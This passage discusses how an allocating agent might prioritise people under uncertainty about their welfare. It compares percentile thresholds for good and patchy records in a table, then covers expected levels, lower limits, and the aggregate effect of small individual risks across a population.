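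| Chance of being below the figure | Good records | Patchy records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 14 | 24 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 11 |
| 1 in a million | 0 | −4 |

At one in a million, the person with patchy records gets priority, although they are probably much better off.

Using expected levels doesn't avoid the problem if welfare has no lower limit. If C had a one in a million chance of being at −100 million and was otherwise at 80, C's expected level would be about −20, and C would again have priority over A. Setting a lower limit would prevent this, but the agent's choice would then depend on where its designers set the limit.

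Ignoring all very small chances creates a different problem, because small risks add up across a population. If each of a million people has a one in 10,000 chance of being in extreme misery, about 100 of them probably are. An agent that dismissed each person's risk as negligible would leave all 100 without help. An agent has no reason to give a large grant to someone picked at random from the million, but it may have good reason to pay for a cheap question that would help find the 100.
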